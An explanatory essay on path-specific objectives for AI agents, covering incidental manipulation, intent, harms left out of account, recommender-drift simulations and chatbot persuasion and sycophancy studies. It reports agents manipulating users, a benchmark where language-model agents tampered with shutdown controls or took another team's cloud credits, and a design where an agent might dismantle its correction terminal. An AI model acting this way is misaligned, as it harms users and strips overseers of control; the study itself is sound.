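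The same error can undo the path-specific agent's good choice in the case of the old headline. Suppose article B also makes the reader familiar with the site's columnists, and the designers treat this familiarity as part of the robust state. If the learned model wrongly attributes to it a share $s$ of the 0.12 extra clicks caused by radicalization, B's score is 1.05 + 0.12$s$. When $s$ is more than about 42%, the score exceeds 1.10 and the path-specific agent shows B again.

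Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem to be common. An action that raises income through the delicate variable usually has other effects too, and these are correlated with high income in the data. Overriding the delicate variable may weaken the correlation, but they see no general reason why it should disappear. More data may not be enough, because players who learn to use the mace without overrating it are likely to be unusual. Their example is an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist buys.

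Designers could look for data where the two variables change separately, for instance by giving some players a mace tutorial without a match against a mace. They could also treat knowledge as delicate, but then the agent would get no credit for teaching people the game. Even the user's original opinions are hard to estimate. The commenter who described the pandas notes that a site has to pool clicks from many users to model opinions, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones. Training only on users who saw a single post would avoid mixing them, but would discard most of the data.

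Carey and colleagues had already warned about proxies, and in the comments on the post they agreed that side effects remain possible without a control incentive, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said they had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues use the new name in their paper, where they explain that it means controlling the variable is a tool for achieving utility. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because an agent can learn to behave as though it were specifically manipulating the variable. The reply granted that there might be "some interesting subtleties".

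The new name makes clear what the definition covers, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's objection. If the score is computed correctly, the agent influences people harmfully only when that influence happens to accompany something it gets credit for. If an effect is misattributed, the agent favours the influential action because of the income the influence brings. Armstrong and Gorman support their claim with a constructed case and an informal argument, so it remains unclear how often trained systems make this error.

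### Is it manipulation?

Many definitions of manipulation require that the manipulator intend the influence. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a test of intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In the trolley problem, a person pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. He would have pulled the lever even if doing so had not affected whether that one person died, so he didn't intend the death.

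By this test, the ordinary agent intends to radicalize the reader when B has its old headline. If B had no effect on her opinions, it would get 1.05 clicks to A's 1.10, so the agent would show A. With the better headline, B would get 1.15 clicks even without that effect, so the agent would still show B. The rough test therefore implies that the agent no longer intends to radicalize her, although it still gets more clicks by doing so.

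Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar difficulty. Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. He would have planted it to kill either one alone, so the rough test implies that he intended to kill neither. Their formal definition avoids this by using the smallest set of outcomes that accounts for the choice, meaning that some alternative would be at least as good if it also produced those outcomes. The agent intends every outcome in that set.

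For the ordinary agent with the better headline, this set contains today's click and the reader's opinions. A would be worth 1.15 with B's click rate and 1.22 with B's effect on her opinions, but it matches B's 1.27 only with both, so the agent intends both. The path-specific agent shows her the same article, with the same risk of radicalizing her, but does not intend to change her opinions. It scores B at 1.15, and A would score the same with B's click rate alone.

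Carey adds a reverse test, which checks whether the chosen action would lose its advantage if the agent lost control of the variable. It gives the same results in this example. Carey proves that both kinds of intention require a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility, just as an instrumental control incentive does. A path-specific objective therefore rules out both kinds of intention for the delicate state, provided the agent's beliefs match the edited diagram.

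The results depend on how we describe the agent, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition of intent to what the agent believes. An agent that believes the income from maces comes from knowledge therefore does not intend to distort the player's ranking, even though it behaves exactly like one that does intend to.

Carey gives another case, suggested by Paul Christiano, of a program that uses Q-learning. The program estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on future states, but if we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, the effect on future states is a side effect. The program is the same either way, and Carey notes that its harmful influence may still be finely tuned to its objective.

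An agent can be to blame for an outcome it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and they reduce it if the alternative was more burdensome. Showing B instead of A raises the probability of radicalization from 0 to 0.3, so if A is no more burdensome to show, both agents have a blameworthiness of 0.3. The probabilities used can be those the agent should have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning is to blame according to the risk he should have known about. For software, the people who should have known are the designers, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, insist that designers stay responsible even if we describe a system as having intentions.

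Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They regard an incentive as neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on an incentive it has, and a randomly initialized system could manipulate people by chance, though this is very unlikely. They also distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers hide an incentive by having the system plan with a causal model in which its outputs don't affect the user, and Carroll and colleagues count path-specific objectives as a way of doing this.

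The path-specific agent that shows B has neither the incentive nor the intent to shift the reader's opinions, but its influence may still be covert and harmful. She probably doesn't know that the choice of article is changing her opinions, and becoming radical may leave her worse off. Carroll and colleagues review several definitions of manipulation, and whether this case qualifies depends on which one we choose. Susser and colleagues require intention, which excludes it. Baron requires only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This fits the path-specific agent fairly well, since its score omits the risk to her opinions.

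*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes the means of influence. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, often covertly, while persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. By this definition, whether showing the reader article B is manipulation depends partly on what the article contains. If it changes her mind with good evidence, showing it to her is not manipulation. If it works by frightening her, its author may be the manipulator, and the agent selected and delivered it.

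"Incidental manipulation" is a reasonable name for what an agent does when it influences people as a manipulator would, but its objective gives it no credit for that influence. Carroll and colleagues use "incidentally" for behaviour that occurs by random chance, but the path-specific agent's behaviour is systematic, since it will show B to every reader with the same numbers.

### How to test a trained model

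To test whether a trained model influences people because the influence is useful, we can make the influence no longer useful and see whether the behaviour persists. Carroll and colleagues suggest a related test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues. If a system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on a person, this is evidence that the influence results from planning.

In the example of the two articles, designers could retrain the agent on simulated readers whose opinions don't affect tomorrow's clicks. With the old headline, the ordinary agent would then switch from B to A. With the better headline, it would keep showing B, even though it had intended to radicalize the reader before retraining. A single comparison can therefore miss an intended influence if the agent also has another reason for the same action.

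Varying B's click rate to find the point at which the agent switches between the articles would be more informative. The ordinary agent switches at 0.48 while the influence is useful and at 0.60 once it isn't. A path-specific agent with an accurate model switches at 0.60 in both conditions. If the learned model attributes part of the influence to the wrong variable, the agent switches somewhere between 0.48 and 0.60 while the influence is useful, and at 0.60 once it isn't. The size of the shift shows how much the influence was worth to the agent.

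Retraining matters because a network that learned to show B when the influence increased its reward may keep showing B in a simulator where the influence no longer does so. Without retraining, this persistence may mean only that the network doesn't detect the difference. Language models can sometimes detect such a difference without retraining, because they can read about their circumstances.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with language-model agents that work in a computer terminal. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team or tampering with shutdown controls. The paper compares two versions of each task. The rules permit the shortcut in both, but it helps to complete the task in only one. Ten models attempted each version of each task three times,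 for a total of 210 runs per version. They took the useful shortcut in about 8% of runs and the useless one in about 0.5%.

The rules permitted the shortcut in both versions, so the difference is good evidence that the models took it largely because it was useful. But the tasks have no live users, so the benchmark doesn't measure influence on people. The models also took a shortcut in only 86 of 1,680 runs across all eight versions of the tasks, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the benchmark records what models do and doesn't reveal their underlying goals.

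If we made the influence useless and retrained a path-specific agent, its behaviour should not change, because its objective is supposed to give no credit for the influence. If the influence became rarer, as the shortcuts did in the benchmark, this would be evidence that the agent had been getting credit for it through some variable the designers left in the score.

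## Which harms does the agent leave out of account?

Removing a causal path from an agent's objective makes the agent ignore losses through that path as well as gains. When radicalized readers tended to leave the news site, the ordinary agent had an incentive not to influence readers' opinions, because it would lose clicks. The path-specific objective removed that incentive.

We can split the effect of an action $a$ on utility, compared with the default action $\bar a$, into two parts:

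$$\mathcal{U}_{a}-\mathcal{U}_{\bar a} \;=\; \left(\mathcal{U}_{a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}-\mathcal{U}_{\bar a}\right) \;+\; \left(\mathcal{U}_{a}-\mathcal{U}_{a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}\right).$$

The left bracket is the path-specific effect, which the agent maximizes. The agent ignores the right bracket, which is the gain or loss that the action produces by changing the delicate state. The partisan feed's 4 extra clicks are one such gain.

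### Ten messages

An invented example shows how large the ignored harm can be. An agent decides how many messages to send a user, up to ten, and earns 1 point for each. If it sends more than three, she becomes distressed and leaves the service. If she stays, the agent earns another 20 points later. The designers treat her distress as delicate, and the default action is to send nothing.

| Messages | What the user does | Points actually earned | Path-specific score |
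|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 + 20 = 23 |
| 4 | Leaves | 4 | 4 + 20 = 24 |
| 10 | Leaves | 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

The ordinary agent sends three messages because that earns 23 points, while sending ten earns 10. The path-specific agent's score assumes that the user stays, which makes ten messages worth 30 points, so the agent sends ten. It actually earns 10 points and distresses the user. This result is worse than the ordinary agent's, even by the reward the designers wrote.

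A different default wouldn't help. If the default were to send ten messages, the simulated user would leave no matter what the agent did. Each message would still add a point to the score, so the agent would send ten.

The agent won't give up even a tiny reward to avoid this harm. Suppose each message after the third earns $v$ points instead of 1. The ordinary agent sends the other seven only if $7v$ is more than 20, so $v$ must be above about 2.86, while the path-specific agent sends them for any $v$ above zero. If $v$ is 0.01, the path-specific agent distresses the user and loses 20 points to earn an extra 0.07.

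*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a more general form of this problem, in which an agent rewarded only for its task may cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for a tiny advantage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose objective covers only moving a box, so it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. The reward in the ten-message example doesn't include distress either, but it still gives the agent a reason to avoid distressing the user, because she leaves when she is distressed. The path-specific objective removes that reason.

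The definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't distinguish protective incentives from harmful ones. The ordinary agent has such an incentive on the user's distress, because its total would fall from 23 to 3 if it sent three messages but she became as distressed as she would after ten. Carey and colleagues illustrate the definition with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control it. A lecturer scored as if attendance stayed the same would put the lecture online for a slight convenience, even if the students then stopped coming and did worse in the test.

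Meta has reported delayed benefits from sending fewer notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes the company's data scientists on an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their usage recovered gradually, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more. On Instagram, engineers at Meta (2022) stopped choosing notifications by how likely users were to click on them and instead chose those with the greatest additional effect on users. They sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Both accounts come from the company, so they are better evidence that sending fewer notifications can help than of the size of the benefit.

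An ordinary agent that planned only a few weeks ahead would have missed the benefit in the Facebook experiment. A path-specific agent would miss it no matter how far ahead it planned, if the benefit came through users' satisfaction and the agent's designers had classed satisfaction as delicate.

### Planning on a false forecast

The path-specific agent plans as though the user will tolerate ten messages, even if it has data on thousands of users who left after the fourth. The designers built this false assumption into the score, so more data would not correct it as it would an ordinary forecasting error. Even a better model of users' reactions to messages would not change the agent's choice.

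*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes deliberately using inaccurate forecasts. The agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to construct a "planning world" that differs from the real one in chosen ways. It works out the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real world. In one design, people can correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Later signals from the terminal don't affect the agent's reward in the planning world, so it has no direct incentive to take control of them.

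The design depends on the false forecast, but that forecast also leaves the agent with no direct incentive to keep the terminal working. Holtman points out that an agent rewarded for making paperclips might dismantle the terminal for spare parts or scrap metal. The proposed remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and give the agent a closer supply of the same materials. The agent will then leave the terminal alone because the closer materials are easier to get.

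A false forecast about one thing can also distort the agent's predictions about other things. Holtman describes simulations in which the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. In the real world the terminal works, so people have less reason to attack, but the agent may still prepare for an attack.

The agent in the ten-message example can make a similar mistake. Suppose that when it decides how many messages to send, it can also spend 5 points preparing an offer that will earn 8 if the user is still there. The ordinary agent sends three messages, prepares the offer and earns 26 points. The path-specific agent sends ten messages and also prepares the offer, for a score of 33. The user has left by the time the offer is ready, so the agent actually earns 5.

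In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the term "effective disbelief" for behaving as if an event could never happen. They show that designers can produce this behaviour without changing the agent's beliefs, by giving it a fixed reward whenever the event occurs. For example, an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

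The proof covers only events that the agent can't influence, but the agent that sends the messages drives the user away itself. Even so, if it could bet that she will stay after ten messages, it would also accept any odds, because its score assumes that she stays. So an agent's ability to predict a harm is no evidence that the agent will avoid it.

### Harm by omission

The agent causes the harm in the ten-message example. It can also fail to prevent harms it didn't cause, as in the barging example, where it had no reason to pull the person out of the river.

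Suppose a user wrongly believes that the service sells her photos. The belief upsets her, and there is a 50% chance that she will leave, which would again cost the agent 20 points. A short explanation would cost 0.1 points and reassure her completely. The ordinary agent sends the explanation, because it gains 10 points on average for 0.1. The designers of the path-specific agent have classed her beliefs as delicate, so the result depends on the default action:

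- If the default is to say nothing, she remains mistaken in the simulation even after the agent explains. The explanation costs 0.1 points and earns nothing, so the agent doesn't send it.
- If the default is to explain, the simulation treats her as reassured whatever the agent does. The agent saves 0.1 points by saying nothing, so it relies on an explanation that nobody has sent.

The same reasoning applies if a fraudster is writing to users and the agent could block him by giving up 0.1 points. If the users' distress is delicate and affects the score in no other way, the agent won't block him under either default, and it won't give up points to warn users about him.

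The agent may still prevent harm when doing so earns it credit by an approved route. If the user asks whether the service sells her photos, and the agent earns a point for a correct answer, it will answer her and correct her belief as a side effect. If the agent leaves its overseer uninformed, it can undermine human control. Carey and Everitt (2023) find in *Human Control* that causal indifference doesn't give an agent an incentive to inform the human properly. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise distinguish indifference from actively helping people to correct the agent, and leave the latter to further research.

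The ordinary agent's help is unreliable too, because it depends on the 20 points. Suppose the user instead stays only because she wrongly believes that closing her account would delete every copy of her photos. The ordinary agent then has a reason, which the path-specific agent lacks, to leave her mistaken or even reinforce the mistake. So the protection that designers lose by cutting the path existed only when the user's interests coincided with the reward. They often coincide in cases of irritation or fraud, which drive customers away, but this is less likely with political opinions.

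### Stability and direct penalties

Farquhar and colleagues promise safety only if the delicate state is stable. The user's distress in the ten-message example isn't stable, because ordinary messages are enough to cause it, so their claim doesn't cover this case. They suggest stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences.

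However, people have withstood this pressure while companies had reasons to hold back. People cope with the apps on their phones partly because an app that pesters its users too much loses them. A path-specific agent may lack this reason for restraint, so it may act in ways that people have not yet been shown to withstand.

The stability condition also doesn't cover a fraudster who sets out to deceive users, because it concerns only actions that aren't aimed at the delicate state. The designers need separate protection against deliberate attacks.

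Designers can also put a harm they know about directly into the reward, but a separate reward term that depends only on the delicate state doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it has the same value for every action. In the ten-message example, a penalty of 50 points for distressing the user has no effect. The score uses her distress under the default action, so ten messages still score 30. In the barging example, a penalty for pushing the person works, but a penalty for the person being in the river would not.

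A penalty of 2 points for each message after the third does work. Ten messages then score 30 − 14 = 16, so the agent sends three and scores 23. But the designers have to know that the fourth message is the harmful one. Suppose half the users can tolerate three messages and the other half eight. If the designers penalize only messages after the eighth, the agent distresses the less tolerant half. If they penalize every message after the third, the agent gives up 5 points for each of the more tolerant users. An ordinary agent could learn each user's limit by observing who leaves, and adjust its messages to keep the 20 points. The path-specific agent could learn the limits too, but it would earn no points for respecting them.

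Designers could estimate the limits themselves and set a separate penalty for each user, but they would need a good account of what distresses people. They classed distress as delicate because it is hard to specify. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their recommender experiment, where they give no corrected return because they "do not really understand what desirable behaviour for user preferences would be".

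Still, designers may be able to name some harms even if they can't rank every value of a delicate state. Designers who can't say which political opinions people should hold may agree that an agent shouldn't send threats, and they can penalize threats directly. If the law forbids them to reward a trading agent for moving a market price, they can limit the size of its orders. When they leave an effect out of account because of the agent's role, as with a judge who ignores political consequences, they want the agent to ignore the harms too.

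Direct penalties work less well for harms that build up gradually. If hundreds of individually harmless posts slowly change what a person cares about, designers can't single out one post to penalize. A later section discusses whether other penalties or constraints can limit such effects without giving the agent a reason to control the person's preferences.

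## How much influence on people remains once the incentive is gone?

Farquhar and colleagues (2022) measured how fast users' preferences drift in a simulated recommender system. A path-specific objective slowed the drift but didn't stop it. How much real people would drift depends on how stable their beliefs and preferences are, and chatbot experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of that stability.

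### The recommender simulation

The simulation, borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Twenty small neural networks recommend articles in parallel copies of this environment. At each step, a network receives a sample of users and picks a type of article for each. A user clicks with a probability equal to their current interest in that type. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. All users become more interested in the type of article the network just showed them, whether or not they clicked.

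After each step, gradient descent adjusts each network to predict the latest clicks better, but it doesn't reward the network for making users easier to predict later. Every 10 steps, population-based training compares the networks and replaces the worst with copies of the best. This does reward changing users, because a network that has made its own users more predictable does better in the comparison.

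Krueger and colleagues had shown this by running 20 pairs of trials, with and without the copying. With it, users' interests changed faster and ended up further from where they began. The effect appeared only in networks that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Among less accurate networks, users' interests changed less with the copying than without it, which suggests that a network has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from shaping its users.

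Farquhar and colleagues used the path-specific objective to compare networks. They scored each network as if its users' interests had followed a baseline, and tried the policy, state and fixed-state baselines in turn. The fixed-state baseline held interests at their starting values throughout the run.

Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the experiment was repeated with 100 random seeds. Drift was the cosine distance between users' original and current interests, which is zero if the proportions between a user's interests stay the same. All three baselines ended with less drift than ordinary training. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations, did marginally better than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as well as before, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

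Loyalty changed as much as it did under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this result, because they had left loyalty out of the delicate state. The result also means the objective did nothing to preserve the mix of visitors.

Users' interests still drifted under every version of the objective, and drifted somewhat even when a policy that learned nothing picked articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the environment isn't stable, so removing the incentive is not enough to make the recommender safe.

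### Why accurate recommendations change tastes

In this simulation, users' interests change fastest when they see the same topic repeatedly. An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, so it repeats their favourite topics and changes their interests even without planning for their future tastes.

A simplified version with two topics shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a user's interest is 0.6 in cats and 0.4 in pandas. Each post adds 0.1 to her interest in its topic, and we then rescale both numbers so that they sum to 1. A site designed to get a click today shows her cats, because she is more likely to click on them. After ten cat posts, her interest is about 0.85 in cats and 0.15 in pandas. A site that alternates between the topics leaves her at about 0.52 and 0.48.

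The accurate site changed her tastes by 0.25 and the alternating one by 0.08. A path-specific agent that freezes her current interests before each decision behaves like the accurate site. On the first day, cats score 0.6 and pandas 0.4, so it shows cats. On the second day, the frozen values are about 0.64 and 0.36, so it shows cats again. The agent is never rewarded for shifting her interests, but the shift still raises the score of the next cat post.

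The alternating site also shows why random recommendations cause drift. By showing both topics equally often, it pushed her interests towards an even split that she didn't start with. A policy with no aim can therefore still change people's interests.

The results for context swapping, in which networks rotate through the copies of the environment, support the same explanation. Krueger and colleagues first tried the method on two simple tests. In one, a network predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, and it can make the first number easier to predict in future by predicting the second badly. Networks trained with plain gradient descent did not do this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

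Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour in both tests close to the level seen with plain learning, except in some cases with few networks and very frequent copying. The second test is a game that each network plays against its own past decisions. With 10 networks and copying at every step, the networks in that game still made the unwanted choice as much as 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues found that the method didn't work in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with their own objective and found that users' interests drifted less under the method than under ordinary training at first, but more by the end. They explain that moving to different users at every step slows learning, so the early recommendations are poor and repeat the same topics less. Later, they say, the variety of users acts as regularization, keeping the network from fitting the quirks of one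 group too closely. The network then predicts better and shows people their favourites more consistently, so their interests move further.

The method was meant to remove an incentive to change users, but it made the recommender better at recommending, which changed users more. If the experiment had stopped early, the method would have looked successful.

### What the simulation can and can't tell us

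In the simulation, an influence persisted after the incentive for it was gone. The simulation also shows that designers can calculate a path-specific objective with little computation, at least when they know exactly how users change.

The simulation doesn't show how much people's interests would drift on a real service, because the programmers chose the rule by which interests change. Krueger and colleagues write that the shift happens in their environment "by construction". They base the rule on the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a false news story makes people find it more believable later, and they presume that people also become more interested in such stories. Farquhar and colleagues set the rate of change at 0.003 for interests and 0.03 for loyalty, but they didn't estimate either number from user data. Krueger and colleagues report that their results keep the same pattern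 only if the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests.

Accurate recommendations narrow the user's tastes under the original rule, but they can broaden them under a different one. Suppose posts in the two-topic example bore the user, so that each one lowers her interest in its topic by 0.1 before we rescale. An accurate site then shows cats until she prefers pandas, and pandas until she prefers cats, which keeps her interests close to an even split.

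Nothing in the simulation pulls users back towards their old interests, because they don't talk to friends, read anything else or forget what they saw. The hypothesis that political beliefs are relatively stable relies on such influences, so we need data on real people to judge it.

### What deliberate persuasion can do

The studies below tested chatbots without path-specific objectives, so they can show how easily people are influenced but not how a path-specific agent would behave. Stability is about actions that aren't aimed at a person's beliefs, so an experiment with a chatbot meant to change people's beliefs mostly tests whether beliefs are manipulable. It still gives a sense of scale, because we would expect such a chatbot to change beliefs more than one that isn't meant to.

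*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual, and both made the models' claims less accurate.

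A second series of experiments compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

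In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Policy opinions are therefore quite easy to change briefly when a system aims to persuade.

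Most of this effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised charity donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus compared with the control group. About four and a half months later, its advantage over professional fundraisers had disappeared.

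Smaller shifts are common when voters already hold firm views. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her.

It may also be easier for a system to weaken people's views than to strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people that tested whether GPT-4 could make their political attitudes stronger or weaker. It only weakened them. If this holds more widely, it would be mildly reassuring about the radicalization of people who already lean towards an extreme, but it wouldn't protect people whose moderate views are weakened.

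People may not notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked both to a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and to a neutral one. They found the two about equally likeable and convincing, and the paper infers that they were unaware of being influenced. That inference is fairly weak, because a test with so few participants could easily miss a modest difference, and because people can notice an attempt to influence them without liking the speaker less.

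A warning can help people resist a chatbot's influence when the chatbot has been instructed to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with 1,500 people in the UK. One group learned only that they were talking to an AI. Another also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. Revealing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Designers couldn't use this defence against a path-specific agent's side effects, because its instructions would contain no intent to persuade.

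### Chatbots that aren't trying to persuade

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest why an agent might persuade people by accident. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and the debaters about 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

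A chatbot rewarded for informative answers will also make many claims. Unlike the persuaders, it has no incentive to pick only those that favour one side, so its influence should usually be weaker. But any selection of facts has some slant, which may be enough to sway people.

In a Yale study, summaries of historical events from popular chatbots shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade anyone, according to the university's press release *AI’s hidden bias* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that the questions were neutral and the answers factually accurate, and describes the shifts as subtle.

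This is closer to the evidence needed to assess stability, because the summaries had an ordinary purpose and still shifted readers' opinions. But such a shift isn't necessarily harmful. A reader who learns something true about a historical event may have good reason to think differently about a related political question. Stability fails only if the side effects are likely to be bad, and an experiment that measures only how much opinions shift can't show whether they are.

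Experiments on sycophancy come closer to measuring harm. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. It arises partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on the same questions. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. In a set of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

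Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot was a modified model, but it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

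| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling right | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.07 points (62%) | 1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points (43%) | 1.04 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

The difference between the sycophantic replies and the others is smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting, but it is still a quarter of the comparison group's rating for feeling right. Friendlier wording had no significant effect, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

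These numbers have two limitations. The experiments had no group that discussed another topic or talked to no one, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. Participants also reported what they intended to do right after the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone apologized.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to return to it, which makes its replies a good real example of how incidental manipulation could arise. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher, and that these replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

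Suppose designers reward a chatbot for the rating a user gives each reply, and class the user's view of her own conduct as delicate. If she gives a high rating because praise is pleasant, the praise affects the score by an approved path, so the path-specific agent still flatters her. As a side effect, she becomes less willing to apologize. If she gives a high rating because the reply has convinced her she was right, the objective gives the agent no credit for that part of the rating. We can't tell from the experiments how the extra 9% divides between these two routes, so we can't say how much less sycophantic a path-specific chatbot would be.

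### Evidence from ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Unlike participants in an experiment, these users chose what to talk about. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

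They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a chatbot might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 a day.

The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written for her. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgment.

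These figures could be too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. They could also overstate what the chatbot caused, because the most common problem was that it validated beliefs users already held, and some of those users might have acted on them anyway. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Serious cases were also more frequent among users who seemed vulnerable or strongly attached to the chatbot. Whether a delicate state is stable may therefore depend on who the user is and what she is discussing, and designers who test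 an agent on average users could miss the people it harms.

As in the sycophancy experiments, users tended to like the harmful behaviour. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the users who give feedback may have changed over that period.

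They also tested a preference model, which is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Its designers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. A preference model of this kind scores the answer itself, not its later effect on the user. If it supplied the reward for a path-specific chatbot, cutting the paths through the user's beliefs would not change these scores.

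### One conversation and many

A recommender or a chatbot may reach the same person every day, so small effects could add up even if each one fades. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, a loss of about 17% a month if the rate was constant. As a rough calculation, if repeated influences add together and fade at this rate, moving a person by 1 point a month would produce a total effect that levels off at just under 6 points, or about 23 points at 1 point a week.

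Both assumptions could be wrong. Opinions may mostly revert within days and then stop changing, and hearing an argument for the tenth time probably has less effect than hearing it for the first. Someone who talks to other people will also encounter opposing influences. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

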